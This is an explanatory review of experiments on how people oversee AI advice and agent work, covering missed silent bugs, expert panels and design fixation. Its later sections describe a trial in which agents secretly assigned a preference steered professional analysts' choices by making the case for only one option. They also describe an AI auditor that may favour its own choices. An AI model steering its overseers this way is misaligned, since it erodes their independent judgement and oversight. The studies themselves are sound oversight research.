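Of the eight datasets, the robot plans are the closest to the work of reviewing an agent. Panels with either kind of help recognised fewer of the dangers in these plans than panels without help. Sonnet itself was worse at recognising danger than the people it was helping. On tasks that spelled out the objects and actions, panels without help refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only 2 that the panels accepted. Sonnet was better at recognising safe tasks, accepting 15 that the panels refused.

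People rarely avoided Sonnet's mistakes when choosing from its list of candidate answers. If its preferred answer was wrong but the right one was also listed, they chose the right one only 11% of the time when judging whether a message was deceptive, and 16% of the time when judging which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. Both are two-way choices, so guessing would have been right about half the time. The researchers had shuffled the answers and hidden Sonnet's ranking, so people weren't simply copying its first choice. The reasons given for the wrong answer may have persuaded them, or these may have been questions on which the wrong answer looks right to both people and models.

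In one example, a chatbot answered a question about eating disorders in a way that assumed the user was male, then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three raters who worked without help recognised the second message as deceptive. Sonnet's list offered both answers but gave a more confident reason for "not deceptive", which two of the three raters who saw the list chose. Shi and colleagues picked this case from those where help changed people's answers most, so it doesn't show what usually happens.

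Gemini's help had a different weakness. The researchers designed it to answer the parts of a question that the model had high confidence in and leave the rest to the rater. But on the questions about cultures, it filled in 96% of the parts, so most people could only review what Gemini had written.

### How accurate must the model be?

Whether help raises overall accuracy depends on how often the model is right. Let p be the share of questions that the model gets right, q₁ the panel's accuracy on those questions, and q₀ its accuracy on the questions that the model gets wrong. Then

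overall accuracy = p × q₁ + (1 − p) × q₀

Help that raises q₁ and lowers q₀ breaks even when the gain on questions the model gets right equals the loss on questions it gets wrong. This happens when

p = fall in q₀ ÷ (fall in q₀ + rise in q₁)

For Sonnet's candidate answers, the break-even is 16.1 ÷ (16.1 + 7.3), or about 69%. Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the questions, so overall accuracy fell slightly. For Gemini's subtasks, the break-even is 14.4 ÷ (14.4 + 11.5), or about 56%. Gemini was right on 63.4%, and overall accuracy rose by two points.

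Both models score better than this on much everyday work. Shi and colleagues kept only datasets on which a test model scored below 70%, so that people would have errors to correct. Sonnet falls just below the break-even point partly because of this selection.

One dataset also accounts for the entire drop in overall accuracy with Sonnet's help. Without it, overall accuracy would have risen by about one point. On its 300 factual questions, which require a web search, panels were 26.3 points less accurate when they saw Sonnet's answers. The version of Sonnet that gave those answers couldn't search the web, although the version that set the benchmark could.

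The break-even changes again if individuals are scored instead of panels and the eight datasets count equally. Accuracy with Sonnet's help then fell by 12.6 points where Sonnet was wrong and rose by 10.7 where it was right, which puts the break-even at 54%. For Gemini's subtasks it is 38%. Voting explains part of the difference. If three people each have a 40% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 35% of the time. If help lowers each person's chance to 30%, the majority is right only 22% of the time, so a 10-point fall for individuals becomes a fall of nearly 14 points for the panel. The 69% figure therefore depends on these questions and this way of counting, and it would be a mistake to use it as a general rule for when to adopt an AI adviser.

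The formula also gives all mistakes equal weight. If accepting a model's error is ten times as bad as rejecting a correct answer, the break-even with Sonnet's figures becomes 161 ÷ (161 + 7.3), or about 96%. A manager who cares mainly about rare, serious errors therefore needs a much better model than one who wants the most correct answers.

### What happens as models improve

The calculation assumes that q₀ stays the same as the model becomes more reliable, which there is good reason to doubt. People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, as in the visual searches that Caruso and colleagues reviewed. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports the same effect among people who label images to train AI systems. Combining several people's labels usually reduced errors. But in one study, when only 10% of the images were positive, adding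 more people raised the share of positives missed, because the typical person was already missing most of them. A second reviewer is therefore least useful against errors that most reviewers miss.

If q₀ fell to zero for people with Sonnet's help, so that they never corrected it, the break-even would rise from 69% to 36.7 ÷ (36.7 + 7.3), or 83%. A good model can reach even that accuracy on many tasks. But help can raise overall accuracy while letting more of the model's errors through. If the model is right 95% of the time and help has the same effects as in the table, overall accuracy rises by about six points, but in every 100 questions about 4 of the model's 5 errors get through, compared with 3.2 without help.

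People's accuracy without advice could change too. A better model makes fewer easy mistakes, and the ones that remain may also be hard for people to catch. People would then catch few of them even when working alone, so advice could not lower their accuracy as much. The harm from advice could therefore rise or fall as models improve, and a study of one pair of models can't show which.

Help doesn't always lower q₀, either. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), an earlier study by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, people saw a model's top two answers to 122 questions on which it had low confidence. On the 46 questions that the model got right, people were 17.4 points more accurate than those without help. On the 76 that it got wrong, they were 5.3 points more accurate, though that gain could be due to chance. The result may differ because a model's second answer is more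 likely to be right when its confidence is split between the top two. Confident errors are probably more dangerous, because nothing prompts the person or the system to take a second look.

### Law students checking court files

A randomised experiment shows that an AI assistant can help people catch more errors, at least when it is usually right and easy to check. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) had 66 law students review debt cases in which the defendant hadn't responded. American courts often grant these claims with little scrutiny. For each case, the students decided whether the files met seven legal requirements, such as that the company that bought the debt had sued in time. In half of the conditions, students had an AI assistant that recommended an answer for each part of a requirement and quoted the passages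 it relied on. In the rest, they used the same files and checklist without the assistant.

Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than students without it and took about a quarter less time. The published rates imply that they caught 65 of 73 defects (89%), compared with 57 (78%) for students without it. They also wrongly rejected fewer sound items, about 12% compared with 18%. Pooling these results gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.4 with the assistant and 1.7 without. The largest gain was on defects that should have reduced the amount owed, where students caught 17 of 18 with the assistant and 11 without.

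Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but on several requirements they accepted a few wrong answers on cases that students working alone had judged correctly. Shi and colleagues found the same pattern, with a less favorable balance between gains and losses. Here the assistant was right on 87% to 98% of cases, depending on the requirement, so students had far more chances to benefit from it than to be misled.

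The time limit could have favoured the assistant. Students had ten minutes for each case, and the software counted any requirement they hadn't reached as satisfied, so slower students would have missed defects by running out of time. The effect was probably small, because the published times imply that students without the assistant needed less than six minutes on average. Worledge and colleagues point out that court staff usually have about four minutes, so the students may have had more time to check the assistant than its real users would.

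The quotations probably helped, but the experiment can't show how much, because no group had the assistant without them. The task was also well suited to checking, because someone who reads that the last payment was on 4 December 2022 can open the cited page and look. A reviewer can't look up whether a six-week schedule is realistic.

### Bugs that pass the tests

Programmers using an AI agent missed most of the hidden bugs in the main experiment of *Looks Fine to Me*. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In two, the code had an obvious bug, which made the automatic checks fail and produced a comment pointing to the problem. In the other two, the code had a hidden bug but passed the checks. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions, and participants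 could read the code, test it with their own examples, or question the agent.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. In a task to add up a gym member's charges, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and 9 of 12 participants fixed it. In another task, the code merged two classes when one ended at the moment the next began, and only 1 of 12 fixed it. Because the rates varied so widely, the 39% depends as much on which bugs the researchers chose as on how well people check.

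The researchers traced what participants did before each of the 43 failures.

| Where the check broke down | Defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the given example | 23 |
| Tested for a different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

Nearly all participants did some checking, but most of those who missed the defect ran checks that could not have exposed it. To find the refund bug by testing, for example, they had to think of entering a charge and an equal refund to see whether the total was zero. Unlike the students in the space capsule experiment, who knew which readings mattered, the programmers had to work out for themselves what might be wrong. Design reviewers are in the same position when a plan omits a step.

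Participants seldom suspected they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Of the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, 10 said they had been more thorough on the one they fixed. However, they gave these ratings after finishing each task, and finding a bug may make someone feel thorough.

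They also spent longer on the tasks where they succeeded, an average of 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8. Part of the extra time must have gone on repairing the code, so this doesn't show that five more minutes of checking would have caught the other bugs. Programming skill seemed to matter more than familiarity with agents. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often gave agents long tasks did no better than those who rarely did.

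A visible failure may have briefly made participants more alert. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after a task with an obvious defect, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people. The bugs also differed in difficulty, although the gap remained after an adjustment for the task. The paper's counts differ by one fix, so the second figure could be 2 of 11 (18%).

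Fading alertness alone wouldn't explain such a low figure. Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the obvious one in the same round, so if their alertness had only faded, they should have returned to about that level. Perhaps a correct answer after a failure reassures people more than it normally would, but chance seems at least as likely an explanation. In the space capsule experiment, students who saw an early failure were still making fewer errors after a run of correct diagnoses.

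The repair rate rose from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second. Between the halves, participants saw how their first three solutions had performed. They then checked about as often as before, but more of their checks targeted the right problem. The feedback may have taught them what sort of bug to expect, or they may have improved through practice.

### Missed errors without an AI

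Every participant in this experiment had the agent, so the 43 failures don't show that the agent made anyone worse at finding bugs. Programmers writing the same functions alone might have forgotten the refunds too. Reviewers also miss many errors in work done without AI. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes two trials in which researchers planted major errors in scientific papers and sent them to human peer reviewers. In one, 203 reviewers found about a third of ten errors, and 68% didn't notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. In the other, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine. These rates are a little lower than the programmers', but the errors and the work were too different for the comparison to mean much.

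The same limit applies to *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026), in which 86 Python programmers judged assertions written by a language model. An assertion is a line of code stating something that should be true when the program reaches it, such as that a total is never negative. The programmers recognized 74% of the correct assertions as correct but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect, and were about equally confident in both cases. If they rejected the other 26% of correct assertions, their d′ was only about 0.6. They were therefore poor at telling the two apart and somewhat inclined to accept. Explanations in ordinary language did not help overall.

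### Experts and planted scores

Expert reviewers didn't do much better when the errors concerned quality. When Dong and colleagues planted wrong AI scores for teaching videos, experts objected to only 44% of them, even though they had already scored each video themselves and been told to verify the AI's scores. Most people who review an agent's plan haven't had that preparation.

Larger errors were easier to catch. Experts objected to 29% of planted scores that were two points away from the AI's original score on the five-point scale, 41% of those three points away, and 55% of those four points away, where the error turned the worst possible score into the best or the reverse. They caught 51% of the scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh. This fits the Greek experiment in which teachers corrected harsh grades less when they believed an AI had proposed them. But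 there were only 9 generous errors and 17 harsh ones, so the difference may come from the particular videos.

The experts often disagreed with one another before they saw the AI's scores, so the right answer was less certain than in the programming tasks. One researcher set the reference scores after reading the experts' ratings and discussion as well as the AI's comments. The researchers discarded 8 of the original 34 planted errors because the experts had no clear consensus or the video alone wasn't enough to decide. This makes the 44% more trustworthy, but it also removes the kind of disputed judgement that is common in design reviews, where several choices may be defensible.

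The AI sometimes caught errors that all of the experts had missed. In a video about cell division, it pointed out that the narrator had placed DNA copying at the wrong stage. All 12 experts had accepted the explanation when they worked alone, and one said they didn't know enough to judge it. A reviewer who rejected the AI's comments more readily would catch more of the planted errors, but might also dismiss a correction like this one.

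### How developers say they check

Developers who use agents at work describe shortcuts much like the ones that failed in the programming experiment. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 of these developers in July and August 2025. The developers did much of their oversight before the agent wrote any code, by setting limits on what it could do, writing standing instructions, agreeing on a plan with it and splitting large jobs into small ones. They rarely watched the agent work, but they reviewed the result afterwards. Some said they read every line when the code would become part of a larger system.

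Others relied on one or more of four shortcuts. They judged the plan instead of the code, assuming the agent had followed it. They took passing tests as proof that the code was right. They skimmed the output for anything odd. And with an unfamiliar language or library, they trusted the agent because they couldn't judge its work. One developer who had shipped a feature in a language he barely knew had reviewed every line and said they "looked legit".

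Each shortcut saves time and may be sensible when a mistake would do little harm. But the silent defects all passed the automatic checks, so a developer who trusts the tests can miss them. Trusting the agent in unfamiliar areas is riskier still, because developers trust it most where they are least able to catch an error. The low repair rate among beginners is consistent with this. A developer who judges only the plan might spot a missing step more easily than in thousands of lines of code, but would not find out whether the agent had followed the plan.

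One developer gave the same request to two different agents and had more confidence when they agreed. Agreement helps only if the agents make different mistakes. In the data from Shi and colleagues, Sonnet's correctness was more closely correlated with Gemini's (0.60) than with the human panels' (0.41). *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families that was worth about two independent votes after accounting for shared errors. A colleague may therefore be a better check than a second agent, even if the colleague is less accurate.

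The interviews show how developers think about review, but not how many errors their shortcuts let through. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, and most gave agents fairly small tasks, so people who supervise day-long projects may work differently. A much larger survey suggests that the pressure to take shortcuts is widespread. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers about reviewing code that colleagues had written with AI. They reported that such code made review more burdensome because there was more of it, its quality was a problem, and the colleagues responsible for it often took poor care of it. Many used AI to help them review, but those who did found it no easier to keep up.

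## What counts as an error in a design decision?

A missed alarm is clearly an error, but the goals and constraints of a design decision leave more than one acceptable option. When a reviewer accepts an agent's proposal that an evaluator considers wrong, the reviewer may have missed a flaw or may just disagree with the evaluator. There are also several kinds of flaw, some of which nobody can check for at the time of the review.

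### Five kinds of flaw

The table shows five ways in which the plan for the booking service could be wrong.

| Flaw | In the booking plan | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Broken requirement | A five-minute cache, although cancelled rooms must show as free within ten seconds | The brief, at review |
| Option worse than an available one on every criterion | A $90 hosting package, although the same provider sells a faster and more reliable one for $70 | The price list, at review |
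| False or unstated assumption | The new service can start without the old bookings, and the company won't grow | The old code, at review; growth, only later |
| Defensible choice made without considering alternatives | A relational database, when the agent looked at no other kind | A record of the agent's work, at review |
| Choice that fits the brief but not the client's real aim | Quicker booking, although rooms are scarce because people book them and don't turn up | A talk with the client at review, or complaints after the launch |

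Most experiments on AI advice test errors like the broken requirement, such as code that ignores refunds. Even a broken requirement is easy to check only if the brief is precise. If the brief had said that cancelled rooms should show as free "quickly", the engineer and the client could have argued about whether five minutes was too long.

No weighting of cost against speed can justify the $90 package, but the engineer can recognize this only if they know the cheaper package exists, and the agent may have left it out. The $90 package may still be the right choice under another criterion, for example if it is the only one that keeps the data in the company's own country.

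A database chosen without comparing alternatives is an odd case because the agent may still have picked a good one by luck. The same habit could produce a bad choice next time. The engineer can't tell from the choice whether the agent compared alternatives, and a list of rejected options at the end of the plan doesn't prove that the agent seriously considered them.

Researchers need a standard to count errors. They can plant the flaws themselves, wait to see how a design turns out, or ask a panel of experts. They can also randomise what the agent recommends, which lets them measure the agent's influence without knowing the right answer.

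### Planted flaws and later outcomes

Seeded errors work best for broken requirements and for options that are clearly worse. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people rated options for everyday decisions before and after consulting an AI adviser. The researchers designed one of four options to be the best under the scenario's constraints and the other three to be worse in recognisable ways. For example, one worse product tied the buyer to a subscription, and another didn't exist. Advisers with a hidden instruction to promote a worse option shifted people's preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones.

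The researchers could call this shift a loss because they had built the options. The claim is more convincing for a fictional product than for the emotional scenarios. The worse responses in those scenarios included avoidance and venting without reflection, but some people might reasonably choose to avoid a quarrel with a friend.

Researchers can only plant flaws they have thought of, and they usually choose flaws that nobody will dispute. It's much harder to plant a mismatch with the client's real aim, because reviewers then need a client they can question. Real plans also contain flaws that nobody planted. If a reviewer objects to one of these, a study that counts only planted flaws as errors will record the objection as a false rejection.

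Later outcomes avoid this problem and can expose flaws that no one could have checked at review, such as a wrong guess about the company's growth. But they also depend on luck. Suppose that 10 of 100 plans are flawed, and that flawed plans finish late 60% of the time and sound ones 20%. Six flawed projects and 18 sound ones will finish late, so three quarters of the late projects had sound plans. Also, if the engineer rejects a plan, nobody learns whether it would have worked, so outcomes alone can't give a false-rejection rate.

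### Expert panels

A blinded panel judges designs without knowing who or what produced them. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) used such a panel to compare two AI systems that carry out social science research. One system ran without interruption. The other used fixed code for its calculations and stopped at three points for a person's approval. Three experts judged whether each study's question was feasible, whether its method could support a causal claim and whether its text matched its results.

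By the headline measure, 72% of the uninterrupted system's runs failed, compared with 16% of the other system's. On the method criterion alone, the figures were 69% and 35%. The second system's overall failure rate is lower than its rate on the method criterion because Zhu and colleagues did not count a run as a failure if the person in charge noticed a flaw and refused to approve the study. That makes sense as a measure of what gets published, but it excludes flawed studies that the AI system produced and the person rejected. The panel's blinding may also have been imperfect, since a record that ends with a person's refusal reveals which system it came from.

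Experts on a panel don't always agree, so researchers report how often their judgements match. In this invented example, two experts each judge the same 100 designs.

| | B says flawed | B says sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says flawed | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| A says sound | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The experts agree on 92 designs, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. If each had labelled 20 designs as flawed at random, they would agree on about 68, because 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the experts achieve:

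κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.92 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.75. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, the average kappa between pairs of experts was 0.67, which they call substantial. If both experts in a pair marked about half of the runs as failures, a kappa of 0.67 would mean they disagreed on roughly one run in six.

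Kappa also depends on how common flaws are. If the experts still agreed on 92% of the designs but each labelled half of them as flawed, kappa would be 0.84. A high kappa doesn't show that the experts are right, because two engineers with the same training could both overlook the old bookings.

### When the labels are wrong

In the example, expert B thinks that 4 of the 20 designs that A called flawed are sound. If B is right and a study uses A's labels, 20% of the designs it labels as flawed are in fact sound. Now take a reviewer who catches 80% of real flaws and wrongly rejects 10% of sound designs. This reviewer's measured catch rate is

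0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 10% = 66%

Of 100 designs labelled as flawed, the reviewer accepts 34, but only 16 of these are real misses. The other 18 are sound designs that were labelled incorrectly, so the reviewer was right to accept them.

Wrong labels of this kind are a good reason to distrust any single catch rate for design work, but a comparison between advised and unadvised reviewers is more reliable. If advice lowered the share of real flaws caught from 80% to 60%, the measured rate would fall from 66% to 50%, a drop of 16 points instead of 20. If advice only stopped reviewers from rejecting sound designs, the measured rate would fall by at most two points. The wrong labels therefore make a real loss look smaller, and can create only a small apparent loss when reviewers catch as many real flaws as before.

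Researchers can discard disputed designs, as Dong and colleagues did with some of their planted errors, but the study then covers only flaws that experts agree on.

### How far competent analysts differ

Choosing how to analyse data is a kind of design decision, and many-analysts studies show that experts differ widely on it. In these studies, independent teams receive the same data and question, and each chooses its own method. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) cites a 2018 study by Silberzahn and colleagues in which 29 teams tested whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of this, and nine did not. In a later study of social policy, 73 teams disagreed about whether the effect was positive or negative.

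*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (*Nature*, 2026) reports a broader test, which took one claim from each of 100 published studies and had at least five analysts independently reanalyse each claim. Of the reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or an unclear one, and 2% found the opposite effect. Fewer matched the size of the original effect, with 34% coming within 0.05 standard deviations of it and 57% within 0.2.

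Direct contradictions were therefore rare, but a marker who treated each published conclusion as the right answer would have marked about a quarter of the reanalyses wrong. Some of those reanalyses probably did contain mistakes, but with human teams it is hard to separate mistakes from reasonable differences in method.

AI analysts make this somewhat easier because researchers can run thousands of them and check every step. Bertran and colleagues had AI agents analyse three datasets about 5,000 times, and an AI auditor rejected a third of the runs as invalid. The remaining runs still produced conflicting results. On a question about television news and political views, some found a positive effect and others a negative one. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was also 34 to 66 percentage points higher when the researchers strongly encouraged agents to search for supporting results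 than when they told agents the hypothesis was implausible. Auditing narrowed this gap but didn't eliminate it.

The auditor's standard is also open to question, because the auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four models that did the analyses. It rejected 18% of Sonnet's runs and 26% to 48% of the runs by the other three models. Sonnet may have done better work, or the auditor may have favoured choices that it would have made.

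In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 agents ten years of trading data for a large investment fund and asked, among other things, how trading volume had changed. Agents that measured volume in dollars found that it had risen by about 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of about 4.6% a year. This choice of measure explained 95% of the variation between the agents' answers. Both answers can be correct, because the price of a share rose. The question didn't specify which kind of volume mattered, so a reviewer couldn't settle the disagreement by checking the data and would have to ask what the client wanted to know.

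Gao and Xiao had one agent list the choices open to the researchers in ten published studies and a second agent rate every option. The second agent rated 952 of the 1,857 options valid, 281 invalid and 624 questionable. Because a third of the options were questionable, labeling each one simply "flawed" or "sound" would often be misleading. In three of the ten studies, the agent rated invalid a choice that the researchers had used to produce their main published result. Either the journal's reviewers missed a flaw or the agent was too strict, and it is impossible to tell which from the rating alone.

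A checklist of known choices wouldn't solve the problem either. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), about a third of 1,120 items recovered from AI analyses by Bertran and colleagues didn't fit the fixed list used to classify them. The paper recommends judging the validity of individual choices as well as whole analyses. This would also help in design review, because a single verdict on the booking plan wouldn't show whether the engineer objected to the cache, the schedule or the database.

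### Randomising the agent's lean

When several options are defensible, researchers can still measure whether an agent influences the choice. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026), in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, asked 50 professional analysts to evaluate a programme with the help of an AI agent. For each of five decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent favoured. The agent made the best honest case for that option, and the analysts didn't know that its preference had been assigned.

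*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the five decisions the analysts had to make about a programme that advised members of a fictional farming cooperative. For example, they had to choose whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and whether to cover all member farms or only the enrolled ones. The last decision was whether to recommend rolling the programme out or ending it.

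The effect of the lean is

share choosing option A when the agent favours A − share choosing A when it favours B

If the agent had no influence, analysts would choose an option equally often, apart from chance, whether the agent favoured it or the alternative. This would hold whichever option was better and whatever the analysts preferred beforehand. Suppose 80% of engineers choose a relational database when the agent favours it, and 40% still do when the agent favours a document database. The agent's lean has moved the choice by 40 percentage points. Averaged over the two groups, engineers went with the agent 70% of the time, where 50% would mean no influence. In the trial, analysts went with the agent's lean on 86% of the analytical decisions, an effect of 72 points.

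This method measures how much the agent influences analysts, but not whether that influence does harm. If both options are defensible, an analyst who follows the agent's preference has made no error, and one who had no preference of their own may have lost nothing. The method also can't separate analysts who found the agent's argument convincing from those who just went along with it. Deciding that both options are defensible still requires the kind of expert judgement that the method was meant to avoid.

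The harm may appear only across many decisions, because agents running on the same model tend to favor the same option. In the experiment by Gao and Xiao, 87% of agents running on the model Sonnet chose one measure of market efficiency, and every agent running on Opus chose another. If all of a company's engineers used the same model, the company could make the same choice on every project where a question came up, even though no single decision was wrong.

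### Design fixation

The company that wants a booking service may already have a shared calendar in its email software that can reserve rooms. An engineer designing from scratch might think of using it, but one who starts from the agent's plan may compare two databases and never ask whether the company needs a new service. If the plan is sound, a study will record its approval as correct. Randomising which option the agent favours wouldn't reveal the overlooked option either, because this measures only shifts between options the researchers have already chosen.

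This narrowing of options after seeing an example is called design fixation. Jansson and Smith described it in 1991 as "a blind adherence to a set of ideas or concepts" that limits a designer's output. *Design fixation* summarises their founding experiment, in which senior engineering students and practising engineers produced as many solutions as they could to problems such as designing a bicycle rack or a kitchen measure for blind people. Some participants saw only the problem, while the others also received a drawing of a possible solution, supposedly to show the required format. *Exposure effects in design idea generation* reports that, on four design problems, features of the drawing appeared unusually often in the designs of people who had seen it.

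Sattele and Ortiz (2025), in *AI as an element to overcome creative fixation in design teams*, note that people tended to copy an example drawing even when they were told not to and even when it showed a poor solution. An error count can include copied features that break the brief, but not the different designs people would have produced without the drawing.

The drawing came with no recommendation and no claim that a machine had made it. Fixation therefore doesn't seem to require trust in a machine, and an engineer sceptical of the agent could still fixate on its plan. Relabelling the plan as "one possible approach" may not help much, since the engineer would still see it before thinking of anything else.

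Something similar happened with AI analysts in a pilot study by Gao and Xiao. The agents first worked alone, then received written reviews from other agents. Many changed their methods, but the spread of their results hardly changed. They then saw the five top-rated reports, and among agents that converged on the same measure, the spread shrank by 80% to 99%. The agents seem to have copied the reports rather than settled the disagreement. On trading volume, for example, 87% of those that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. Experts on a panel could likewise reach a high kappa by seeing one another's ratings, so they should record their own judgements before seeing anyone else's.

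Seeing an example can also help a designer. Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan (2015), in *Fixation or inspiration?*, combined 43 design studies and found that people who saw examples produced fewer categories of ideas and more ideas related to the examples, but that their ideas were also more novel. An engineer who has read the agent's plan might therefore consider fewer kinds of solution but develop one of them further. To find out whether this trade-off is worthwhile, researchers would have to ask engineers for their own proposals, with and without showing them the agent's plan, and compare the proposals' quality and variety.

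## Do experts follow an agent when several choices are defensible?

Experts usually followed the agent in the closest test so far. Herdagdelen and colleagues flipped a coin to decide which of two options an AI agent would favour, and professional analysts chose that option 86% of the time. The researchers had picked pairs in which neither option was wrong, so it is less clear what the analysts would have done if the agent had favoured a bad one.

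### A farm programme and four choices

Joren and Tamkin work at Anthropic, which makes the agent, and Herdagdelen belongs to its fellows programme. In Anthropic's post about the trial, *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), they say they wanted to test the assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter.

The analysts' client was a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for its members. About 40% of the farms had chosen to join. The board wanted to know whether to end the service or extend it to every farm, and would extend it if the service raised productivity by about 3% to 4%. A Chinese news article, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), adds that the board hadn't defined productivity. The analysts had to define it themselves and make three other choices, each of which could move their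 estimate by several percentage points.

The table lists the options and the share of analysts who chose the one their agent favoured. The last column is calculated from those shares, assuming the agent favoured each option equally often.

| Decision | Options | Followed the agent | Effect of the lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% | 84 points |
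| How to weight farms | Equally, or by production | 90% | 80 points |
| How to compare farms | By change over time, or by level | 82% | 64 points |
| Which farms to cover | Enrolled farms, or the full membership | 81% | 62 points |

Comparing changes means measuring how much more the enrolled farms improved after joining than the other farms did over the same period. Comparing levels means comparing the productivity of the two groups, adjusting for other differences between them.

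The choice of which farms to cover could by itself decide the outcome. Suppose 40% of the farms joined, and the service raises output by 6% on those farms but would do nothing for the rest. An analyst who covers only the enrolled farms reports 6%, well above the board's threshold, while one who covers the full membership reports 0.4 × 6%, or 2.4%, which is below it.

The 50 analysts were new to farming, but all had passed a test on causal inference, the methods for estimating what a programme caused, and 90% rated themselves proficient or expert. Just under a third had two years or less of professional experience in analysis. Each worked for about an hour with Claude Code, a coding agent, running on the model Claude Opus 4.8.

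In hidden instructions, the researchers told each agent to treat its assigned preference as its own and to raise it when the analysis reached the relevant choice. They told it not to lie, invent data or hide unfavourable results, and allowed it to abandon the preference if the evidence clearly pointed the other way. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), none of the analysts suspected that someone had chosen the agent's preferences for it.

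### How much the lean decided

Across the four analytical decisions, the agent's lean had an effect of 72 percentage points (95% confidence interval 60 to 83). If no analyst reacted against the agent, the lean decided 72% of the choices. In the other 28%, the analyst would have chosen the same option whichever way the agent leaned. The lean was set by a coin flip, so it matched that option about half the time, which adds 14 points of agreement that the agent didn't cause. 新智元 counts these coincidences as influence when it warns readers that AI has an 86% chance of taking over their judgement.

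KIberblick reports that in 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a side, so there was no declared view for it to overturn. The researchers think that many analysts had no opinion at that point. In 39% of decisions, the analyst neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, and the researchers attribute its influence to "making the case for only one option".

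Analysts often deferred to the agent even when they had already stated a preference. In the 38 cases where they had done so before the agent gave its view, they switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them and 6% of the time when it agreed (consistent with 12 of 20 cases and 1 of 18). Herdagdelen and colleagues report a difference of 53 points, which is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). One analyst had spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan. The agent wrote the code, then argued against the plan on two decisions, and the analyst gave way in a single line.

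The agent's preference had a smaller and less certain effect on the final recommendation. When the agent favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended extending it, compared with 36% when it favoured ending it. The researchers put the effect at 17 percentage points (p = 0.069), so a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time if the agent's preference had no influence. They suggest that analysts had little left to judge by this stage, because the estimate usually fell on one side of the board's threshold or the other.

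However, the agent could also affect the recommendation through the earlier choices. The researchers correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service using only the leans on the four analytical decisions. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. This analysis was exploratory, and with so few analysts a prediction can fit partly by luck, so the leans might predict another group's recommendations less well. Some effect is still to be expected, since the leans changed the choices and the choices changed the estimate. An engineer who questions only the agent's final proposal for the booking service, but accepts its forecast of visitor numbers and its definition of "fast", could be steered in the same way.

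KIberblick also reports that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Late registration gives weaker protection against researchers picking whichever analysis gives the result they want. The delay hardly matters for the 72-point effect, which is large and simple to calculate. It could matter for the borderline results, but the researchers reported those as not significant.

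### When every agent has the same lean

The researchers told the agent to take sides, so an agent without such instructions might influence people less. But it would still have preferences. In a separate check, an agent that wasn't assigned a side chose the same five options in 91% of runs. The trial doesn't show how hard that agent would argue for them.

If every analyst's agent favoured the same option, the analysts' agreement could look like independent confirmation. Suppose 72% of analysts follow their agent and the rest split evenly between the two options. If all the agents favoured the same option, 86% of analysts would choose it, and two analysts picked at random would agree 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14² ≈ 0.76). If opinion were evenly divided without an agent, they would agree half the time.

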